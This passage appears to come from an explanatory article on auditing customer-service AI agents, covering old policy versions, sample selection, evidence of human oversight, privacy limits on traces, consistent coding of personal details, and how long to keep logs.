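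Old policy texts are easy to overlook. Suppose a shop extends its returns window from 30 to 60 days in September, and an auditor later reviews conversations from June. Without the old policy, every return correctly refused between days 31 and 60 would look like a breach.

The auditor should also choose which conversations to review. If the company picks 200 good ones, the auditor can't tell from them how the AI agent handled the rest.

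The company also needs evidence of human oversight, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart does not prove it. The company needs to name the reviewer, define what that person can decide and when they must step in, and record what happened when the system went wrong. Many mid-sized companies have a policy on keeping logs but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system.

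### Customers' privacy

Much of this evidence is private. A trace can contain more about a customer than the conversation does, because the agent may have retrieved a whole account record to answer one question. Under Spain's law, data protection rules limit what the auditor can see.

Consent and retention rules can also leave gaps in the evidence. In Spain, a company's duty to record a phone complaint applies only if the customer expressly agrees. The company must keep the recording or a transcript at least until it has told the customer the outcome, which may be months before the annual audit. Customers who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the surviving recordings may not be representative of all phone complaints.

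Removing personal details protects customers but can hide a fault from the auditor. In the Instagram breach, the key evidence was that the email address in the request differed from the one on the account. If a company blanks out both addresses, the auditor cannot see the mismatch. Replacing each address with a consistent code, such as "email A" for the one in the request and "email B" for the one on the account, lets the auditor see the mismatch without learning either address.

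Codes work less well for free text, where a customer may describe an illness or a divorce in a way that identifies them. For these conversations, the auditor can read the originals on the company's own systems without taking copies away.

The company also has to decide how long to keep the logs. If it deletes them after three months, it may be unable to find the customers harmed by a fault discovered in the fourth. If it keeps everything for five years, a single break-in could expose five years of conversations. It could compromise by keeping all logs for a few months and a random sample for several years, drawing the sample before anyone knows which conversations will look bad. An auditor could then still estimate how common a fault was, though the company could no longer contact everyone affected.
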